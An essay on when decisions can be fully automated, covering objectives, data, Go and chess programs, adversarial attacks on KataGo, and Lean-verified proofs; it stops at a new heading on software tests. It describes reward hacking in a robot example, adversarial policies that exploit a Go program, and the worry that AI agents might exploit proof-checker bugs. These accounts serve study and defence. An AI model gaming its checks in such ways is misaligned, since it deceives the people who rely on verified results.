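# When a decision can be fully automated

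## What full automation of a decision means and the two conditions for it

In a fully automated decision, a system both chooses and acts, and no person approves the individual case. A bank's computer makes such a decision when it declines a card payment. A navigation app does not, because the driver can ignore the turn it suggests. Writers in economics, management and military studies commonly name two conditions for full automation. Someone must be able to specify the objective (the stated goal used to score every outcome) fully in advance, and there must be plenty of representative data for telling one situation from another.

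### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Soldiers will recognise this sequence as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a National Interest article about their later research, illustrates the four parts with the decision to carry an umbrella. The data are records of past weather, which a model uses to predict how likely rain is today. Somebody must then judge whether the risk of getting soaked outweighs the bother of carrying an umbrella. The action is to take the umbrella or leave it behind.

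Prediction here means using available data to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a face in a photograph or translating a sentence as well as forecasting. Judgment means working out the payoffs, which are the values of taking each action in each situation. Suppose getting soaked causes someone 10 points of misery and carrying an umbrella causes 2, whether or not it rains. If *p* is the chance of rain, going without an umbrella causes 10*p* points on average, so the umbrella is worth carrying whenever *p* is above 20%. A neighbour who hates carrying things, and for whom the umbrella causes 6 points, should carry one only when *p* is above 60%. If the forecast is 40%, the first person should take an umbrella and the neighbour should not, because their payoffs differ even though the forecast is the same.

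A machine can make the prediction while a person does the rest. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a car that beeps when another vehicle is probably in the blind spot. The driver still decides whether to pull out. Gmail's Smart Reply offers three possible answers to an email, and a person chooses whether to send one. It produced 10% of all Gmail responses within weeks of becoming the default in 2018. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that automating the decision too requires being able to specify the desired action for every prediction the machine might make. This is easiest when there are only two actions, such as accepting or rejecting a credit application.

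Between advice and full automation there are intermediate arrangements. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, sets out five levels:

- L0: a person does the work, perhaps with information from a machine.
- L1: the machine proposes, and a person decides and acts.
- L2: the machine prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves it.
- L3: the machine acts alone within limits that a person set beforehand, while somebody watches and can veto or halt it.
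- L4: the machine acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all.

A quick way to tell L3 and L4 systems from those at lower levels is to check whether the action goes ahead when nobody intervenes. Nobody approves the individual case at L3 or L4, so both count as full automation under the definition above, though Ghanem reserves the term "full autonomy" for L4. A supervisor with a working stop button is still a real safeguard, and whether a system had one can greatly affect how it turned out.

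Full automation moves human judgment to an earlier point rather than removing it. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if people can specify precisely when the machine should take each action, one act of human judgment can apply to many situations. An error in that judgment then affects all of those situations.

### A goal that is written down and a goal that is complete

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) states the two conditions most plainly. It must be possible to specify the decision fully in advance ("if X then Y"), and there must be lots of data to classify situations ("X or not X"). Lindsay says only that full automation "may be feasible" where both hold. In their bolder 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation of many organisational tasks where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and expect people to keep the advantage where both are missing. This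 gives two propositions to test, that a decision meeting both conditions can safely be fully automated and that a decision lacking either cannot. A failure where both conditions are met would count against the first, and a success where either is missing would count against the second.

"If X then Y" describes a rule, which names an action for each situation. But the example in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* is a video game, where nobody writes down what to do in each position. The designers instead supply a score to maximise and millions of past games to learn from. The two approaches fail in different ways. A rule fails in situations its author didn't foresee, while a machine given an objective finds its own actions, including ones that would have appalled the author.

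A household robot instructed to keep its owner dry has a clear, measurable goal, but it could satisfy that goal by handing over an umbrella every morning of a drought or by locking the front door. The instruction was written down but incomplete. A complete objective ranks every outcome the system can bring about in the order its owner would. Dryness was only a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, which was a comfortable day out. Locking the door would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the owner wanted. Testing the robot against the objective would not expose the fault, because the robot would pass. Ghanem makes the same point about software, where a check compares a program with its specification and so cannot detect a harm that the specification permits. Only the owner of the requirement can decide what it should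 have been.

Completeness is easier to reach for some decisions than for others, even within one profession. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that some medical diagnoses lead directly to a treatment plan, so a developer could set the response in advance and leave the doctor little to add. Treatment for diabetes, depression and hypertension varies between patients, partly because their needs differ. For these conditions, Goldfarb and Lindsay would show the machine's prediction to a doctor and let the doctor decide.

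Agrawal and colleagues describe a way around the problem of writing the goal down, in which a machine learns by observing a human operator. With enough observations, the machine predicts what the person would do and then does it. People have driven millions of kilometres in sensor-laden cars to supply such records. Nobody has stated an objective for driving, because the payoffs are implicit in the drivers' choices. This makes the two conditions harder to separate and weakens any claim that full automation needs an explicit goal. However, the data must now contain good choices as well as the full range of situations.

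### How much data, and data about what

"Plenty of data" can refer to amount or coverage. Representative data cover the situations the system will encounter, in roughly the proportions in which they will occur. A large dataset can still be very unrepresentative. Boston College's *Machine learning systems need informed (i.e., human) oversight* gives the example of a dermatology system whose training data lean towards white patients and whose output may therefore be faulty for others. Adding more photographs of pale skin would do very little to correct this.

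Data can also be representative at the time of training and later stop being so. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. It can happen when a system is moved to a new place or when the world around it changes. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper on autonomous weapons, says that a model trained in one environment and used in another will produce outputs that are confident but wrong. A system's confidence therefore doesn't show whether its current situation resembles its training data.

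The records themselves can also lack relevant information. A file of ten million loan applicants may include every kind of applicant and still omit what a loan officer notices in an interview. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) starts from a finding that dates to 1954, that even very simple algorithms often outpredict experts, and asks why people should stay involved at all. Its answer is that a person may have information the training data do not encode, and no algorithm can recover information that was never in the data. The paper therefore argues that whether the machine beats the person on average matters less than whether adding the person's judgment would improve the best machine one could feasibly deploy. Even when the machine predicts much better than the person, full automation can lose useful information that only the person has.

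The summary of *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), the longer study published in *International Security*, uses the phrase "quality data and clear judgment". "Quality" is the better word because the 2020 essay had already required data to be relevant, unbiased and free of manipulation, even though its table, below, labels the columns only by quantity.

Since no data set covers everything, a system needs a fallback for situations it cannot classify, such as stopping or passing the case to a person. The lecture notes *Uncertainty, Data Quality, and Decision Thresholds* call this "pause when unsure". Ghanem builds the fallback into the limits on the machine. An accountable person authorises a class of actions in advance, and the machine must wait for approval before taking any other action. If the action cannot wait, the machine cannot take it. Pausing when unsure works only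 if the system can detect that it is unsure, and distribution shift undermines that ability. The cases a machine hands back are also not fully automated, so a low error rate means little without knowing what share of cases it handed back.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's table

Crossing the two conditions gives four combinations. Goldfarb and Lindsay name an outcome and an example for each.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
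|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

Logistics and administration meet both conditions because peacetime bureaucracy has already given them structure: forms, categories and settled procedures. A 2022 Georgia Tech release about the pair's research gives a civilian example. The mining company Rio Tinto runs self-driving trucks on its own sites, where maps and traffic patterns are abundant and predictable, and the trucks need little human help unless a road closes or an obstacle appears. Strategy and command meet neither condition because information is missing and people disagree about the goal.

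In the table's mixed cells, only one of the two conditions is met. When data is plentiful but judgment is difficult, the machine sorts through more material than people could read, and people put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing it. When the goal is defined but data is sparse, the machine can act but has too little data to act correctly. Its errors go through quickly, because a clear goal doesn't force anyone to stop and think as a vague one does. The military argument based on this table belongs in the discussion of weapons.

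Three of the table's examples are kinds of work, but "targeting error" is a kind of failure. This could lead readers to infer from a machine's failure that its data must have been sparse, which would make the table impossible to disprove. A fair test has to judge the goal and the data by what people knew, or could have found out, before the system went into use.

The table applies to single tasks, and a job contains many. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes a ride-hailing business in which software finds the route and bills the passenger, while a human driver deals with crowded streets and the passenger's safety. Asking whether "driving a taxi" as a whole meets the two conditions would hide this division of work.

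### A similar list from DeepMind, and an older distinction

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, reached conditions close to these two through engineering. His Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), lists three marks of a problem suited to AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function to optimise against, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. His examples are the board game Go and protein folding, which involves working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A single protein could take an estimated 10^300 shapes. The data came from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over several decades, and a prediction counted as useful if its average error was smaller than the width of an atom.

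The clear objective and the data match Goldfarb and Lindsay's conditions. The simulator is an addition, because it lets a system generate the experience it lacks, so automation may still be possible when records are sparse. A large search space helps identify problems where AI is worth the effort, but automation doesn't require one, since machines handle many decisions every day that involve little search. Protein folding is not a decision in the sense used here, because the system predicts a shape and a scientist decides what to do with it. Its success is therefore evidence only about automated prediction.

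In the early 1960s, the economist Herbert Simon made a related distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions. LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*, a management textbook, defines programmed decisions as those to which a manager can apply structure and routine, and nonprogrammed ones as novel and requiring thought. A BCcampus textbook adds that the rules of a programmed decision can be laid out and taught to somebody else, while nonprogrammed decisions generally rest on poorly defined criteria. These definitions combine the two conditions for full automation, because a novel decision lacks data and one with poorly defined criteria lacks a clear objective. The two conditions are often met or missed together, but the 2020 table adds two cells for decisions that meet only one.

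Simon also forecast that machines would take over many "programmable" business decisions within a few decades and that fears of mass unemployment were misplaced. Dhar (2016), in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, judged him right on both counts. The annotated reading list *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* says he was wrong about the long-term impact of computerisation, "but everyone was". Both assessments can be right, since a forecaster may correctly identify which decisions to automate and still miss the wider effects of automating them.

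### Whether two conditions are enough

Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems at New York University, thinks the cost of mistakes should be considered from the start. He maps problems on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, or how much better than random today's best systems can do. It runs from coin tosses at the far left through long-term investing, short-term trading, high-frequency trading, fraud detection and spam filtering to driverless cars near the deterministic end. The vertical axis is the cost per error. An upward-sloping "automation frontier" separates problems for machines from problems for people, because the more an error costs, the more predictable a problem must be before a machine should handle it. High-frequency trading falls on the machine's side, even though prediction there is barely better than chance, because each mistake loses little money. Diabetes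 prediction fell on the human side in 2016 because a missed case could lead to the loss of a limb. A problem moves right on the map as data improve and up as regulation tightens.

Plentiful data doesn't make an outcome predictable. Anyone can record a million coin tosses and state the payoff of a bet exactly, but the next toss is still a guess. Both of Goldfarb and Lindsay's conditions hold, at least on a literal reading, yet the machine has learned nothing that helps it predict the toss. Dhar also worries about edge cases, situations the machine encounters for the first time, where nobody knows quite what it has learned and an error may do far more harm than usual.

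Ghanem goes further and considers five properties of the action itself: its consequence if wrong, its reversibility, its time-criticality (how the time available compares with the time a competent reviewer needs), its verifiability (whether a check exists that is independent of the machine that acted), and its exposure to adversaries who can influence the machine's input. L4 requires an action that is quickly and automatically reversible, low in consequence, easy to verify and hard for an adversary to influence. Removing duplicate security alerts qualifies. Blocking a suspicious internet address with a block that expires automatically reaches L3, and changes to a program's login code need a person's approval each time. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". The paper leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each organisation,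 and Dhar's frontier has no numbers either, so two careful people could apply either scheme to the same system and disagree.

A defender of the two conditions can reply that a complete objective already accounts for every error, with very large penalties for irreversible harms, and that an adversary who changes the inputs is one more source of distribution shift. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues similarly about a longer list by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who name eight features of tasks that suit machine learning. Three of them restate the two conditions (well-defined inputs and outputs, large data sets, clear feedback on clear goals), and the requirement that the pattern should not change quickly is about distribution shift. Tolerance for error and not having to explain a decision can reasonably be treated as matters of judgment, as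 the article does. But the requirement that a task need no physical dexterity can't be, because it concerns action, the part of a decision that the two conditions don't cover.

Even where the absorbing move works, payoffs identify only the best action available to the machine, not whether that action is good enough to take without a person. An error rate that is excellent for a spam filter, such as one in a thousand, would be alarming for a surgeon. Verifiability is hard to absorb for another reason. People seldom know beforehand that their objective is complete or their data representative. They believe it, and when they are wrong, an independent check or an action they can undo limits the damage.

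## Go and chess, where the rules fix the goal and play supplies the data

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules of Go, like those of chess, determine which moves are legal, when the game is over and who has won, so a program can score any finished game without asking a person. Winning is also the only goal, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

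The same rules supply the data by acting as a perfect simulator, which Hassabis accepts as a substitute for records of the past. A program can play against itself for as long as its computing budget allows, and every game ends with a known result. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about 10^170, and a billion games of 200 moves each would reach at most 2 × 10^11 of them. A program therefore has to judge nearly every position by its resemblance to others.

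### From human games to self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from expert human games, then had it improve by playing against itself, and combined the resulting networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and became much stronger.

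*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The program, AlphaZero, received the rules, the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games, but no advice on how to play.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and estimates the result on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. During training, it ran 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation plays forward from the current position until it reaches one that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the result from that position, and the search includes the estimate in the average for every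 move along the path.

Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values the position at *v* = 0.2, a slight advantage for White. The search must now decide which move to examine next. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, write out the selection rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. In simplified form, each move gets the score

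average value + α × probability × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *n* is the number of simulations that have tried this move, *N* is the number that have tried any move, and α controls how much the search explores. The second part of the score shrinks as a move gets more attention, which steers the search towards neglected moves. Say that after 100 simulations the three moves have had 60, 30 and 10 tries, with average values of 0.10, 0.35 and −0.20. With α = 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/61, or about 0.20. B scores about 0.45 and C about −0.11, so the next simulation tries B. The network preferred A at first, but looking ahead has turned up better results for B.

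Suppose the counts after all 800 simulations are 200, 560 and 40. Dividing by 800 gives the search's move probabilities, **π** = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). AlphaZero picks a move at random with these probabilities, so it will probably play B. It chooses Black's reply in the same way, with the same network, and continues until the game ends. If White wins, the result *z* is +1. AlphaZero then adds the position, **π** and *z* to the training data.

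Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

- (*z* − *v*)² measures how far the estimate was from the actual result. Here it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.
- −**π**ᵀ log **p** measures how badly the network's probabilities match those from the search. Here it is −(0.25 log 0.6 + 0.70 log 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.1), or about 1.09.
- *c*‖θ‖² penalises large values among the network's adjustable numbers, θ, which discourages it from fitting the quirks of particular games. The constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

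If training moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and the value to 0.4, the first term falls to 0.36 and the second to about 0.83. The second term's minimum here is about 0.75, when **p** equals **π**. The better network guides the search in later games, and the better search gives the network better targets. The loss doesn't include any human opinion about good play.

AlphaZero also broadens its data by mixing random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries moves the network rates poorly. Without the noise, it might never return to a good move that the network rated poorly early on.

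Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and each copy then played a 100-game match at one minute a move. Its opponents in chess and shogi, Stockfish and Elmo, were champion programs that evaluated positions using methods designed by humans.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
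| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated games at once. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish, in a fuller evaluation with three hours on the clock for each game. The version in that paper trained on Go for 13 days and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

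These are very good results for full automation, though each covers a single game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method does carry over, because somebody can write down the rules of the next game just as exactly.

### When the rules or the pieces are hidden

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, plans without a copy of the rules. Its network learns from experience to predict the promising next moves, the likely result and any points scored after each move, and the search uses these predictions instead of an exact simulator. The real game must still supply the legal moves and the result, so MuZero needs a stated goal and somewhere to practise as much as AlphaZero does. It also has a new source of error, because a search that relies on wrong predictions can recommend a bad move.

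Hidden information changes what a good move is. In chess or Go, a player should choose the move that leads to the best position. In poker, a big bet on a strong hand makes money only if opponents sometimes call it, and they will stop calling if the player never bets on a weak one. The value of betting with one hand therefore depends on what the player would have done with all the others. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that the most successful earlier methods recast the game in terms of what everybody can see, which takes more computation the more hidden information there is. This is feasible in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands, but not in Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways.

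DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego in 2022, though top players could still beat it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how it learned without search, through self-play with a training rule designed to settle on a strategy that opponents cannot exploit.

Sokota and colleagues have since overtaken them with a program called Ataraxos. It has one network for arranging the pieces, another for moving them, and a third for estimating what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The third can learn from self-play because the program has a record of both sides' pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many plausible arrangements from these estimates, plays each candidate move forward under them, and raises the probability of choosing the moves that did well. It then picks a move at random according to the new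 probabilities, since a predictable player is easy to beat.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training took 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash's, and cost a few thousand dollars. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Programs are achieving similar results in other games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

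Stratego meets the two conditions about as well as chess does, since its rules make the winner clear and a program can play itself without limit. Yet machines passed the best humans at chess decades before they did at Stratego. Meeting the conditions made automation possible, but someone still had to invent a method that worked.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo had learned from 56.6 million games against itself and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues set out to beat it. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could place stones or pass. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

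The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two changes. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that always loses learns very little, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won more than half its games, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched further ahead.

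Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After KataGo's final move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Wang and colleagues then hand-coded a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

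The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version, and the new adversary found a weakness that no simple rule could remove. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps a move, far more than it needs to beat any human. At ten million steps a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 1.01 million games and computing equal to 14% of KataGo's computing budget.

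The adversary is nevertheless a terrible Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank on a public server. It wins by getting KataGo to form one unusual shape, a cyclic group, which is a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. The adversary first places a small, dead-looking group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it with such a chain. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly encircles the loop from outside and captures the whole chain.

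In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its chain at any point before move 189, and a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture, so pausing when it was unsure would have come too late. More search time doesn't reliably help either. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion search steps in each of five positions where it still had a winning move, and it chose a losing move every time.

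People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then carried out the same plan without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on the KGS Go server against its strongest program, which had no connection to the research team. Pelrine also beat the program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used cyclic groups to beat several other top programs.

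### Why 56 million games left a gap

A policy is a way of choosing moves. In self-play, the same policy, or a recent version of it, plays both sides, so the games mostly contain positions that policy leads to. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested to Wang and colleagues that programs of this kind struggle to judge groups of stones that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare. Another 50 million games of the same sort would mostly add more of the positions KataGo already handled well, but an opponent can steer the game into other positions.

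Real training runs stop well short of the idealised self-play that, in theory, arrives at a strategy no opponent can exploit, so even weaknesses that are easy to find may survive training. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines one way in which training can go wrong. The network learns from targets that its own play produced, so early mistakes can distort everything it learns afterwards. Where an exact solution was available, the paper looked for theoretically lost positions that the losing side went on to win in self-play because the other side, run by the same network, made a mistake. The network then learns that a lost position is good. The paper found evidence of this problem, though its proposed remedy did not consistently reduce such cases.

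Ataraxos's designers prepared for unfamiliar opponents, because humans reach positions that are rare in the program's own games. While training the network that guesses hidden pieces, they randomly switched parts of it off, a standard way to help a network handle new inputs. This may well help, but twenty games against a champion, even one looking for weaknesses, are a much weaker test than a million games against a program built to find them. KataGo also had a strong record before it faced such a program.

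### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's training added the missing positions from December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated network, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 search steps a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of the same defence. By May 2024 KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as the network that Wang and colleagues had beaten, but a new adversary still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps a move. The adversary used the same trick with a larger, more oblong loop. Another adversary needed no loop. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and could not recapture because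 of a rule against repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps a move, but its attack worked less well against deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues also tried an arms race, alternating for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The resulting program lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had already met. The last adversary, trained against the finished program, won 42% of games when the program searched for 65,536 steps. A separate adversary, using less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race made attacks that use little computation less effective against a program that searches deeply.

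For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had proposed that this might make it misjudge large groups. The team trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack at 65,536 steps. The comparison is not like for like, because the new program was weaker than KataGo, at roughly the level of top humans. But it had much the same vulnerability despite its different network, which leaves self-play as a likely cause.

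To a person, the loops in these attacks are minor variations on one idea, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. The programs learned to handle the examples they were shown without learning the idea behind them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the programs against new ones. Another option is to train against a varied population of players rather than just one.

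KataGo lost under exactly the rules it had trained on, so the fault must lie with the data, not the goal. A defender of the two conditions can fairly say that the data were never representative of what an opponent could do. But people could hardly have noticed this from the number of games or from KataGo's results. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. They found it by using a second learning program to search for it deliberately. Such a gap is tolerable in Go because the worst that a program playing unattended can do is lose a game.

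## Proofs and software, where a computer can check the result

The rules of Go determine the score of every finished game, so a program can play against itself and grade its own practice. Most work outside games has no such rules, but some of it has a checker, a program that scores finished work. A calculator can check a sum, and a set of tests can check new software by running it on sample inputs. Given a set of problems and a checker, a language model can make as many attempts as its developers can afford, and each graded attempt becomes training data.

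### Training against a checker

Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes it from two other ways of training a language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. In preference tuning, it learns to produce answers that score well with a second model, which predicts what people like. With verifiable rewards, an ordinary program scores the answers, for example by comparing them with known correct ones.

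Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the general aim of such training as

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

where *x* is a problem, *y* is the model's answer, *r* is the score and E is the average over problems and answers. If the checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this average is just the share of attempts that pass.

One widely used method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model's four attempts end in 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only 408 is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

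- The passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73.
- Each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58.

Training raises the probability of the words in the passing attempt and lowers the probability of the words in the others, in proportion to these numbers. The model becomes slightly more likely to multiply the way it did when it got 408. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the useful problems are ones the model solves only some of the time.

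Somebody has to supply the problems, unlike in self-play, where a Go program reaches new positions just by playing. The checker in this example also scores only the final answer, so an attempt that reached 408 through two mistakes that cancelled out would earn the same reward as a sound one.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A proof can be checked even when nobody knows the answer beforehand. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines write mathematical statements and proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check every logical step. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Translating a proof into such an exact form used to take a lot of work. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest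 way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it could pass. Accidentally making a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it and nothing will look wrong.

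Some statements are hard even for experts to check. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

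### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ. Knowing where ζ equals zero helps mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are. Mathlib's formal statement is short: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project in which people wrote this down, well before anyone had a proof.

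On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The certification answered four questions:

- Is the formal statement right? Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version.
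- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. One checker, con-leche, checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. An older version of con-leche had given no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. This is a good example of a fallback, since the program stopped instead of guessing.

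Joachim Breitner had built the proof checker con-leche only months earlier. *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people were finding more of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked to, but still gave con-leche a proof that it will never accept a false theorem.

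*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different methods that appeared together in a simpler "toy" problem, and guided the work to the matching situation in the real one. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a person picked the problem and the direction, and the model did much of the rest. Mathematicians could accept the result without anyone having to read 17 million lines.

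The data condition looks weaker here than it did in Go. No data set contained proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, or of anything very close to it. KataGo had nothing to check its moves against during a game, so it lost when it misjudged a rare position. Claude could be wrong on almost every attempt without doing any harm, because Lean would reject the failures. A machine can do without representative data when each result can be reliably checked and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

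However, mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao's view that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics. The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians could not yet tell how many new ideas it offers to other fields, and Lean does not measure this.

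### Why tests are only a proxy in software

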